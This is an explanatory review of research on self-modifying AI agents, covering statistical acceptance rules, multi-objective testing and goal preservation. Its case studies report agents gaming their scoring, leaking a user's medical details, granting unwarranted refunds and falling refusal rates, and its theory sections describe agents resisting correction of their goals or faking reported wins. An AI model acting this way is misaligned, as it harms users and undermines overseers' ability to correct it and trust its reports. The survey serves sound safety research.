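Confirmation prevented false acceptances, but it took eight or nine times as many comparisons to raise the final success rate by about two points. The shared budget had no advantage over a separate 5% rate for each test. When the researchers required more accurate answers from the program, none of the rules made any errors, and confirmation only added comparisons.

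In a second set of simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But almost all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, so preventing them hardly improved the system. It also rejected many real improvements. When the largest available gains were small, runs with the shared budget accepted 0.3 improvements on average, compared with 1.3 when each test had its own 5% rate, and made about a quarter as much progress.

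Wu and colleagues also used the method to train an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat its parent on 3,941 of 25,000 randomly drawn images and lost on 954, so it replaced the parent. The next candidate, which the simple rule would have accepted, had appeared 0.43 points better during development. On 25,000 new draws it won on 401 and lost on 405, so the system kept the first candidate. A later check on different images found a difference of only 0.04 points.

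A shared budget can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that a system that gathers only a limited amount of new evidence for each candidate will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes, even if real improvements are always available. The proof covers a class of tests that includes those in their second set of simulations. Improvement stops because the allowed error rates shrink until the evidence can no longer meet them. Collecting more evidence for later candidates can avoid this, but the amount needed keeps growing.

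The method has already influenced other systems. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that may change only its harness and a small adapter attached to a fixed model, with an error budget for accepting changes. On 52 software tasks, the agent's added mechanisms, including searching over several attempts and repairing failed ones, raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Because the gains came from these mechanisms together, they are not evidence that the error budget itself helped.

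### Gains on failures and losses on successes

A real gain in the average can still hide losses. Cai and colleagues, in their theory of reliable self-evolution, split the change in an agent's average reward into two parts, one from tasks the incumbent fails and one from tasks it already handles. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the amount that improvements on failed tasks add to the overall average, and D the average size of the change on the other tasks, whether up or down. The overall gain is then at least:

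L − (1 − Z)D

Suppose the assistant fails 40% of its tasks, and a candidate's improvements on those tasks add five points to the overall average. If its results on the other tasks change by no more than five points on average, it can lose at most 60% of five points, or three points, so the overall gain is at least two. Cai and colleagues' rule accepts a candidate if tests support a positive gain even after allowing for errors in each estimate. If the chances of error over the whole run sum to a small number, the total gain is very likely to be at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

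Allowing for the worst case prevents this rule from improving a system that is already very good. If the assistant succeeds on 96% of its tasks and the rule allows an average change of five points on the tasks it handles, the possible loss is 4.8 points. Fixing every remaining failure would gain only four, so no candidate can pass, even one that harms nothing. Cai and colleagues' alternative rule subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of the largest loss allowed, so it can still accept improvements beyond this point. But they prove that, in the worst case, the minimum expected number of test runs needed to confirm an improvement doubles each time the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one halves.

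Their theory also helps developers find out why a system has stopped improving. They can retest rejected candidates on new tasks. If few of those candidates are good, the proposer needs improving, and if many are, the test is too weak. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the target was a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks. The rule rejected a candidate with a measured contribution of 14.6 points because the test was so small that the real figure could have been as low as 3.8. Further runs supported a contribution of at least 5.5 points.

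### Testing several objectives at once

With several objectives, noise makes it harder for a good candidate to pass. Suppose the assistant's engineers add privacy and speed to task success, truthfulness and caution. They accept a candidate only if a separate test on each of the five objectives shows that it is no worse, within a small margin. If the candidate harms nothing and each test has a 90% chance of confirming this, the chance that all five do is:

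0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%

This figure assumes that the tests are independent. If their results tend to rise and fall together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 90%. For a harmless candidate to have a 90% chance of passing all five tests, it needs about a 98% chance of passing each one, which takes nearly 60% more tasks per objective.

For some claims, but not all, using five tests gives a bad candidate more chances to get through, so each test should be stricter.

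Suppose the claim is that the candidate is no worse on any objective, when in fact it is much less cautious. It must pass all five tests to be accepted, and it has at most a 5% chance of passing the one for caution. The other four tests can't raise its chance of acceptance, so the engineers can run each test at a 5% error rate without correcting for the number of tests.

Suppose the claim is that the candidate is better on at least one of five objectives. If it is actually better on none, it still has five chances to look better by luck. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false gain is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The usual remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests, which gives 1% for each test here.

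A Pareto improvement is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. The engineers can test each of the five objectives for "no worse" at the 5% level and for "better" at the 1% level, and accept a candidate that passes all the "no worse" tests and at least one "better" test. A candidate that is worse by more than the margin on some objective, or better on none, then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. If the engineers choose in advance which objective should improve, they can test for "better" on that objective alone, at the 5% level.

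Testing several candidates in the same round requires another correction. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, present a system called BranchCert that either accepts one candidate or concludes that none of them qualifies. Each candidate must meet a requirement on every target, such as a gain on one group of tasks and no loss on another. The two conclusions need different corrections:

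- **Accepting a candidate.** Any of the unqualified candidates could pass by luck, so the error rate has to be divided by the number of candidates. It does not have to be divided by the number of targets, because a candidate that fails a requirement can pass only if the test for that requirement is wrong.
- **Concluding that none qualifies.** This is a mistake only if the tests reject a qualified candidate. An error on any target could do that, so here the error rate has to be divided by the number of targets but not by the number of candidates.

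With ten candidates and five targets, an overall error rate of 5% can be split equally between wrongly accepting a candidate and wrongly ruling one out. Each test for accepting a candidate then uses a significance level of 0.25%, and each test for ruling one out uses 0.5%.

BranchCert reduces testing by running the incumbent only once on each task and comparing every candidate with that result. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict which tasks each version will pass. In six recorded runs in which Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert reached a correct decision in every round after an average of 19.4% of the possible tests. However, its guarantee covers only the tasks in the table, so a candidate could pass legitimately and still do no better than the incumbent on new tasks.

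Combining the tasks into one average would avoid most of these corrections, but it would bring back the problems of a single score.

### Gains that make later learning harder

A gain that is real when the system accepts it can also leave the system less able to improve later, and tests of current performance can't detect this. Cai and colleagues construct an example in which the first update succeeds, but the updated agent can no longer produce a modification that qualifies.

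Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study one way a system can mistake noise for a real gain. A learning system chooses a predictor from a family of possible predictors. A larger family can fit more patterns, but it can also fit noise. In their example, a system labels points on a line as positive or negative by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on any d + 1 points, even random ones. Raising the degree never makes the fit to the existing data worse and often improves it, so a system that judges itself by that fit may keep raising the degree. With 20 examples and a degree of 19, it can fit every example without having learned anything about new points.

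The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the size of such a family as the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Here, a family is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find nearly the best predictor in it, whatever the source of the data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin show that a self-modifying system keeps this guarantee if and only if all the predictors it could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the size of each version's family isn't enough, because a series of small but different families can combine into one whose VC dimension is infinite.

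They propose a two-gate rule, different from a rule of the same name in Cai and colleagues' theory. Before looking at the validation data, the engineers fix a limited family of predictors and find a number ε such that, with high probability, the measured and true error rates differ by no more than ε for every predictor in the family. They also choose a minimum improvement τ. A candidate must then pass two gates:

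- Its measured error must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
- All the predictors it could choose from must belong to the fixed family.

The proof that each accepted change is a real improvement takes one line:

true error of candidate ≤ its measured error + ε ≤ incumbent's measured error − ε − τ ≤ incumbent's true error − τ

Every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, so the system can accept only a limited number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the limit is 20 changes.

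Unlike the tests with fresh tasks, this rule can reuse the same validation data in every round. The margin ε covers every predictor in the family at once, including those the system tries after seeing earlier results. However, a large family requires a large margin, and the margin stops being valid if the engineers adjust the family or the thresholds after looking at the data. The system must also be unable to alter the gates.

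The theorem concerns worst cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often work well on new data even when their capacity far exceeds what is advisable under the theory. A system that grows without limit may therefore still work, but no general guarantee covers it. Their strongest negative result also assumes that the system is rewarded for greater capacity as well as for fitting the data. A useful limit is hard to calculate for an agent that can add tools, memory and code.

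Too little capacity can also be harmful. In another of their examples, a system must learn a cut-off among the whole numbers, which is normally easy. If it changes to a design with a fixed number of memory states, it can no longer learn every possible cut-off, however many examples it sees. An edit that saves money by shrinking an agent's memory might score well on current tasks but cause this kind of loss later.

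### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine measures an agent's capacity for further improvement by looking at the agents that come from it. Wang and colleagues designed it for coding agents that edit their own code. It keeps a tree of versions and repeatedly decides whether to test an existing version on one more task or have one produce a new version. To choose which version to build on, it adds together the test results of each version and all its descendants. Here is an example with invented figures:

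| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Its own result | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| First descendant | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Second descendant | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Total | 30 of 60 (50%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose Q over P because Q's descendants have done better, whereas a system that used only each agent's own score would choose P. The machine's choice is partly random, so agents with few results can still be chosen.

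Wang and colleagues checked whether these totals predict how well an agent's best descendant will do. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.78, with more weight given to estimates based on more test results. The scores used by two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, had correlations of 0.29 and 0.44. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the three correlations were 0.63, 0.38 and 0.27, in the same order. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers excluded the results most closely connected with the descendant whose performance they were predicting.

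The Huxley-Gödel Machine also produced a slightly better final agent. Both methods started from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much computing time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1% and the original 34.8%, so at least part of the gain was not specific to the tasks used in the search.

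Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew exactly how well each agent's descendants would do could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their result assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score matters, and that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none.

That last assumption suits a search in an isolated test environment, but not an assistant that people use while it is changing, because a version that deletes their files does harm even if its descendants are excellent. The method also pools passes and failures on one kind of task. If the assistant's most capable descendants tended to be the least cautious, the total would favour their ancestor and wouldn't reveal the problem. The engineers could keep a separate total for each objective, but they would then have to decide which losses to accept.

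## What happens to values that no score measures?

An acceptance rule can protect only the objectives on its list. If nobody scores privacy, even the strict Pareto rule can accept an update that leaks users' documents. Although most updates have little to do with privacy, there are two reasons to expect unmeasured values to decline overall rather than rise and fall by chance. Raising the measured scores may use up something the unmeasured values need, and a habit that raises the scores may do harm in situations the tests don't include.

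### When values share resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse the first problem with a simple model:

- The world has several attributes that people care about, and more of each is better.
- The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point a system can raise one only by lowering another.
- People give the system a score that covers only some of the attributes.
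- The system keeps changing the world until the score is as high as the resources allow.

Their example is a program that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. This limit represents limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score.

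Suppose the program starts with 1 on each measured attribute and 7 on each unmeasured one. It then raises the first two equally and takes the resources equally from the other two:

| Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Measured score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3 | 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6 | 3.7, 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7 | 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
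| 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Every change raises both measured attributes, so the strict Pareto rule would accept them all. The first two changes are real improvements, and designers who checked at that point would conclude the score was working well. The last change raises the score by about 0.1 but lowers overall value by about 1.9.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and get a higher score.

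A minimum may be tolerable, so this doesn't yet show that people end up worse off. The loss can be as large as you like if two further conditions hold. First, increasing any attribute far enough must make the outcome impossible or bad. This is typical when each extra unit of an attribute brings less value or uses more resources than the one before. Second, at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the loss can occur whichever attributes the designers included, as long as they left one out.

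When a self-modifying assistant improves its scores, values that no score measures can lose out because they compete for the same limited resources. Asking for confirmation takes time from other tasks, and every privacy instruction takes up space in the prompt. But real systems usually stop optimizing well before their scores reach the limit. Some unmeasured values also improve along with the measured ones, as when an assistant that learns to check its facts also becomes more careful with files.

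Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a milder conclusion by assuming that an agent partly cares about what people want. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality. If people give aspect i a weight of wᵢ and the tests reward it with a weight of rᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight were:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect that the tests cover
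- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an aspect that they do not cover

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the tests drive the agent's behaviour. Suppose the tests cover only one of two equally important aspects, all the weights are 1, and λ is one half. The agent then treats the untested aspect as half as important as the tested one. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the tested aspect, when people would want 50%. The untested aspect ends up worse than people would want, but still above its minimum.

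### Holding values fixed or revising the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the system to leave every unmeasured attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a gain overall. But in the example this would prevent all progress, because with diversity and well-being at 7, the remaining resources allow only 1 each for revenue and engagement. It is also hard to build a system that avoids affecting many things that nobody has listed.

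The other remedy is for people to revise the score regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. In the example, the score should cover revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then people should stop the program. This works only if the system changes things slowly compared with how often people review the score, and never wastes resources. A wasteful system could ruin an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, so people would have to switch it off immediately to be sure of avoiding a loss.

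Combining the remedies can produce the best possible outcome. At each review, people choose the attribute that brings the most value for its resources and the one that brings the least, and the system trades these two while holding the others fixed. It could first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, raising overall value from 16 to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and engagement, raising overall value to 20.

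In all these cases, the people know what they value and can see how much of it they have. Their only difficulty is putting it into the score. But if nobody notices that the community's well-being is falling, nobody will add it to the score at the next review.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to improve one measured ability, coding. It starts with a single coding agent and keeps an archive of working versions. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions that score well and have few descendants. The parent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

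After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The path to the best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have blocked that path. The gains also carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the final one solved 59.5%.

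Zhang and colleagues used benchmarks that did not measure safety. They warn that if benchmarks leave out properties people want, self-improvement could worsen an agent's misalignment from one generation to the next. They ran the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour. In another experiment, however, one version raised its score without making the improvement the score was meant to measure.

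Ren and colleagues describe a later system, Live-SWE-Agent, that modifies its own tools while working on a task. This leaves less time to check for side effects before a change takes effect.

### Four routes to losing safety

Other researchers have tested directly whether agents become less safe as they improve at ordinary tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-modification that has unintended, undesirable results. They studied four routes:

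- **Model.** Language models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves gave less safe responses afterwards. In two models that the researchers followed for 200 training steps, safety declined gradually.
- **Memory.** A coding agent built up a memory of strategies from software tasks. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.
- **Tools.** Agents created a tool for a harmless task, then received a similar task that involved a security risk. Across eight language models, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average.
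- **Workflow.** A program optimized the steps that a coding system follows. The system's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Its new workflow wrote three answers and picked one, and it tended to pick a more detailed answer, which could also be a more harmful one.

The tool figure has no earlier measurement to compare it with, so it shows that tools agents make for themselves are often risky, but not that the agents had become less safe.

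Sometimes the change was sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved about as safely as before for many rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. After that, its behaviour quickly got worse. The ratings measured customer satisfaction, but not how much of the company's money the agent gave away.

Shao and colleagues tried some simple repairs, which only partly worked. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the optimized workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

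### How harmless experience can make an agent less safe

In these experiments, safety didn't have to compete with coding for resources. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation: records of completed tasks make an agent more likely to act and contain little about when to refuse.

They let agents collect experience from harmless tasks on websites, then gave them harmful ones. Since the extra text might have distracted the agents, the researchers also tested them with a longer set of instructions in place of the experience. These are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded:

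| Model | No experience | With experience | Same length, no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer instructions raised the rate by three points at most, so the content of the experience caused most of the increase. Retrieving more records for each task made the agents even less safe. Each record was harmless, so checking them separately would have found nothing wrong.

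### SEABench and the unchanged twin

An agent that has modified itself may fail a safety test that it would have failed anyway. To isolate the effect of self-modification, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with one that used the same language model but could not update itself.

The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user called Alice, whose 89 files of records included emails, bank accounts and medical appointments. In the first stage, the self-modifying agent received feedback on whether it had completed its tasks, and it could edit its standing instructions, memory or tools. In the second stage, it could make no more changes, and the researchers tested both agents on new tasks that they could complete safely. Neither agent received feedback on safety, so no measure of safety guided the self-modification.

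| | Unchanged twin | Self-modifying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 257 of 720 (35.7%) | 340 of 720 (47.2%) |
| Safety failures on the selected tests | 0 of 720 | 316 of 720 (43.9%) |
| Safety failures on every version tried | 833 of 3,435 (24.3%) | 1,105 of 3,435 (32.2%) |

The second row exaggerates the difference, because Das and colleagues were searching for these failures. They started with tests the twin had completed safely, then used a program to rewrite each test up to five times to find a version that the self-modifying agent would fail and the twin would pass. The zero therefore partly results from this selection. These cases show that self-modification can cause such failures, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

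The third row is less selective because it includes every version of the tests that the program tried. Across these versions, the self-modifying agents failed about a third more often than their twins. The tests still came from a search for failures, and many were rewrites of one another, so the difference in ordinary use could be larger or smaller.

One of the failures began with a rule for organizing family trips. An agent using Grok 4.3 added an instruction to share all relevant details in family logistics, including health and financial details, without waiting for Alice to ask. This could save time when Alice is arranging a trip with her father. Later, Alice asked the agent to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner because of a morning appointment. The agent told him that she was having a gynaecological examination, and gave the doctor's name and the time. This was partly due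 to Alice's request, which mentioned the family style and asked for "the complete context", but the twin received the same request and handled it safely.

Agents that edited their tools had the highest failure rate on the selected tests, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for those that edited their instructions and 37.1% for those that edited their memory. One agent wrote a hike-planning tool that showed booking references unless the agent turned on an option to hide them. An instruction to share too much can conflict with another instruction, but a tool discloses the information whenever the agent runs it with the wrong setting.

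### Would a longer list be enough?

Developers can respond to a loss by measuring what they missed, as OpenAI promised to do for sycophancy after its GPT-4o update. The same problem is then less likely to go unnoticed, but protecting the new objective may harm the old ones. Zhao and colleagues tested an agent whose memory held only records of carrying out harmful requests. When they added records of refusing such requests, far fewer harmful requests succeeded, but the agent also refused more harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

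The list may also need to grow faster than anyone can extend it. Wang and Huang point out that every new tool can interact with the tools an agent already has. A calendar and an email program may each work properly, while an agent that uses both sends someone's medical appointments to a colleague. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own test, T tools need this many tests:

T + T(T − 1)/2

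Suppose the engineers write five tests for every tool they add:

| Tools | Tests needed | Tests written | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 210 | 100 | 48% |
| 40 | 820 | 200 | 24% |

Some tools hardly interact, and one good test may cover many pairs of tools, so the gap in testing may be smaller than it appears. But an agent that builds its own tools can create new things to test without anyone deciding to add them. The engineers also write their tests before they see the candidate, which may have abilities that no earlier version had.

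An incomplete score does not always cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single number can sometimes rank all the relevant options correctly. A score is dangerous when it omits something important or gets it wrong, and the system can exploit the error. Engineers therefore don't need to list everything, but they can't tell from the list alone whether it omits something important.

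### Do hidden tests help?

Hiding the tests makes it harder for a system to tailor its changes to them. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the scoring less often when they couldn't see the code that checked their work, but they still sometimes did.

Hidden tests also help show whether a gain carries over to new tasks. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that updated their memories or skills while trading in a simulated market. The tests the agents used to choose updates agreed with tests on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. A stricter acceptance rule cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The stricter rule did not predict performance on the unseen episodes any better, and it was safer mainly because it accepted fewer updates.

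But hidden tests and evaluators that the system can't edit still measure only what their designers thought of. In SEABench, the failures happened even though the safety scores were hidden from the agents throughout. The agent that revealed Alice's appointment was following a rule it had learned from feedback on completing tasks, not trying to beat a test.

### What an unchanged twin can and cannot reveal

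The engineers can find a loss that nobody thought to measure by giving the same requests to the assistant and an unchanged twin, with the twin's actions confined to a test environment, and comparing the results. Someone who compared the two messages about dinner would notice the medical details even if the company had no score for privacy. An automatic measure of how far an answer has moved from the original, like the index in SAHOO, could flag the difference, but a person would still have to judge whether it was harmful.

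Without the unchanged twins for comparison, the engineers might have blamed self-modification for all 1,105 failures in SEABench's larger count, even though the twins failed 833 times.

This kind of comparison has several limits:

- It reveals only differences. In SEABench's larger count, both agents failed in 591 cases, so the twin's result would not have revealed a problem. A value that the original already neglected can stay neglected.
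- It covers only the situations that the engineers test. If they had compared the agents only on family trips, the new rule would have looked like an improvement.
- It doesn't identify the change responsible. Das and colleagues point out that this would require a second twin that differed from the agent in only one update. Lin and colleagues took a step in this direction by switching off everything an agent had learned and testing it again.

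People also can't read every pair of results from an assistant that handles thousands of requests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that could narrow the search by looking for signs of risk in an agent's written reasoning. On test cases from Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs from agents that had edited their instructions or memory, but only 54.8% from those that had edited their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool's code.

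## Would an agent with a single utility function keep it when it rewrites itself?

The agents in these experiments became less safe without comparing their old goals with new ones. A more capable agent might make that comparison. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to preserve them.

An agent deciding whether to change its goals judges the change by its present goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and could adopt the goal of burning them. The changed agent might be very successful by its own standards, but the present agent refuses the change because it expects that it would then spend its life burning books.

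The argument applies to the agent's goals, not its abilities. The agent has good reason to adopt a faster algorithm, because it would help for the rest of the agent's life. But a subtle error in its goals would last just as long, so Omohundro expects such systems to study themselves closely and write their goals down explicitly before changing anything.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a theorem. At each step, the agent's policy π chooses an action a′ and also the policy π′ that will make the next choice. If h is everything that has happened so far, the policy's value is:

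v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

Here u is the present utility function, and γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The last term is an average over what the agent might observe after the action. The best policy, π*, always picks the action and next policy with the highest value. Hibbard proves that it never replaces itself:

1. Suppose that π* hands over to a different policy because that policy has a strictly higher value.
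2. The new policy must then do better than π* after at least one possible observation.
3. The utility of the history up to that point is the same for both, so the new policy's next choice must be worth more than the next choice of π*.
4. But π* always makes the choice with the highest value, which is a contradiction.

The agent uses the same u at every step, so it judges the whole future by its present goals. The proof also assumes that γ is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches only for a strict gain. The second assumption is hard to meet on ordinary computers, which other people and programs can access.

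### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that goal preservation depends on how the agent calculates value. In their model, each action includes a move in the world and a choice of the next utility function. Let u₁ be the original function, u₂ the next one and so on, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the histories after each step. They compare three kinds of agent:

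- A **hedonistic** agent maximizes u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, so it scores each step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent maximizes u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, but it predicts the future as if its present policy will choose every later action.
- A **realistic** agent maximizes the same sum as the ignorant one, but it predicts each later action from the policy it will actually have at the time.

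Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win. After the change, later versions would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1. The three agents would value their options as follows:

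| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because 10 is the highest value any future can have. It would do so even if it correctly foresaw its later behaviour. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make the change by accident. The realistic agent expects 0.6 now and 0.1 per step afterwards, so it refuses.

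Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by u₁ in the situations it reaches. A policy that acted worse in one of those situations would lower the expected total, so the agent would not have chosen it. Hibbard showed only that some best policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every best policy, however the agent breaks ties, and it allows harmless changes such as faster code.

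Like the Gödel machine, a realistic agent would leave its weights unchanged, because it would foresee that doubling the weight of task success, as in the earlier example, would later lead it to accept candidate C.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification will do. It also covers only changes to the agent, not to what the agent observes. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function but might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

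### Preserving the exchange rates

If an agent's utility function combines several objectives, preserving the function also preserves the relative weights of those objectives, including any mistakes in them. Suppose the earlier assistant's function counts task success and caution equally. After five updates, it scores 65 on task success and 70 on caution, and its engineers realize that each point of caution below 70 should count double. Leaving the weights alone would lead to scores of 80 and 60, which total 140 under the current function. Correcting the weights would keep the scores at 65 and 70, which total 135. A realistic agent would rate the correction as a loss of five points, so it would have a reason to prevent the change.

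Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agent is safe only if u₁ is what people want. If people specified u₁ incorrectly, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. Researchers use the term corrigibility for the opposite property, a willingness to accept correction.

One partial remedy is to make the exchange rates depend on facts the agent can learn. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. The agent can find out whether the conjecture is true without changing its utility function. Similarly, the engineers could make the weight on caution depend on how much users mind losing files.

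If an agent is meant to learn what to value, its initial utility function has to depend on what it learns. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning instead replaces the initial function with later ones, a realistic agent will want to turn the learning off. And if the engineers tell the agent to learn from the wrong people, it will preserve that mistake too.

### Löb's theorem

So far, we have assumed that the agent can calculate what its next version would do. That is unrealistic when the next version is more capable, because an agent that could predict its successor's every choice would hardly need a successor. The agent then has to trust its successor for more general reasons.

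Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T:

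1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. It doesn't know which actions the successor will consider, so it can't check the proofs in advance.
3. It therefore needs to prove, in T, that any action T proves safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P itself.
5. If T could prove the statement in step 3, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including deleting all of its users' files. Its proofs of safety would be worthless.

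The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P is true". If T proves L, it also proves that it has done so, and the two together give a proof of P. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". If T also proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then it proves "if T proves L, then P is true", which amounts to L. Since T proves L, it also proves P.

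An agent can avoid the contradiction by using a stronger system than its successor does. If it adds to T the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, it can trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can trust only agents that use a still weaker system, so the system would have to weaken with each generation. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that agents instead hold a belief, outside their logic, that the logic is reliable, and extend this belief to proofs from any source. A commenter objects that this only creates a new system that justifies trust in the old one but not in itself.

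*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that an agent can still get stuck even if it may also act whenever it proves that a proof of safety exists. The agent might prove that an action is either safe or provably safe, without proving which. Proving either one would let it act, but it has proved neither. The problem also extends beyond agents that search for formal proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves, and it constructs two logics that avoid this.

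### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with preliminary proofs about agents that maximize expected utility. In the simplest proof, the agent chooses a plan for every situation at once. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions, it can never do better by modifying itself. But this result is little help in understanding trust, because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation.

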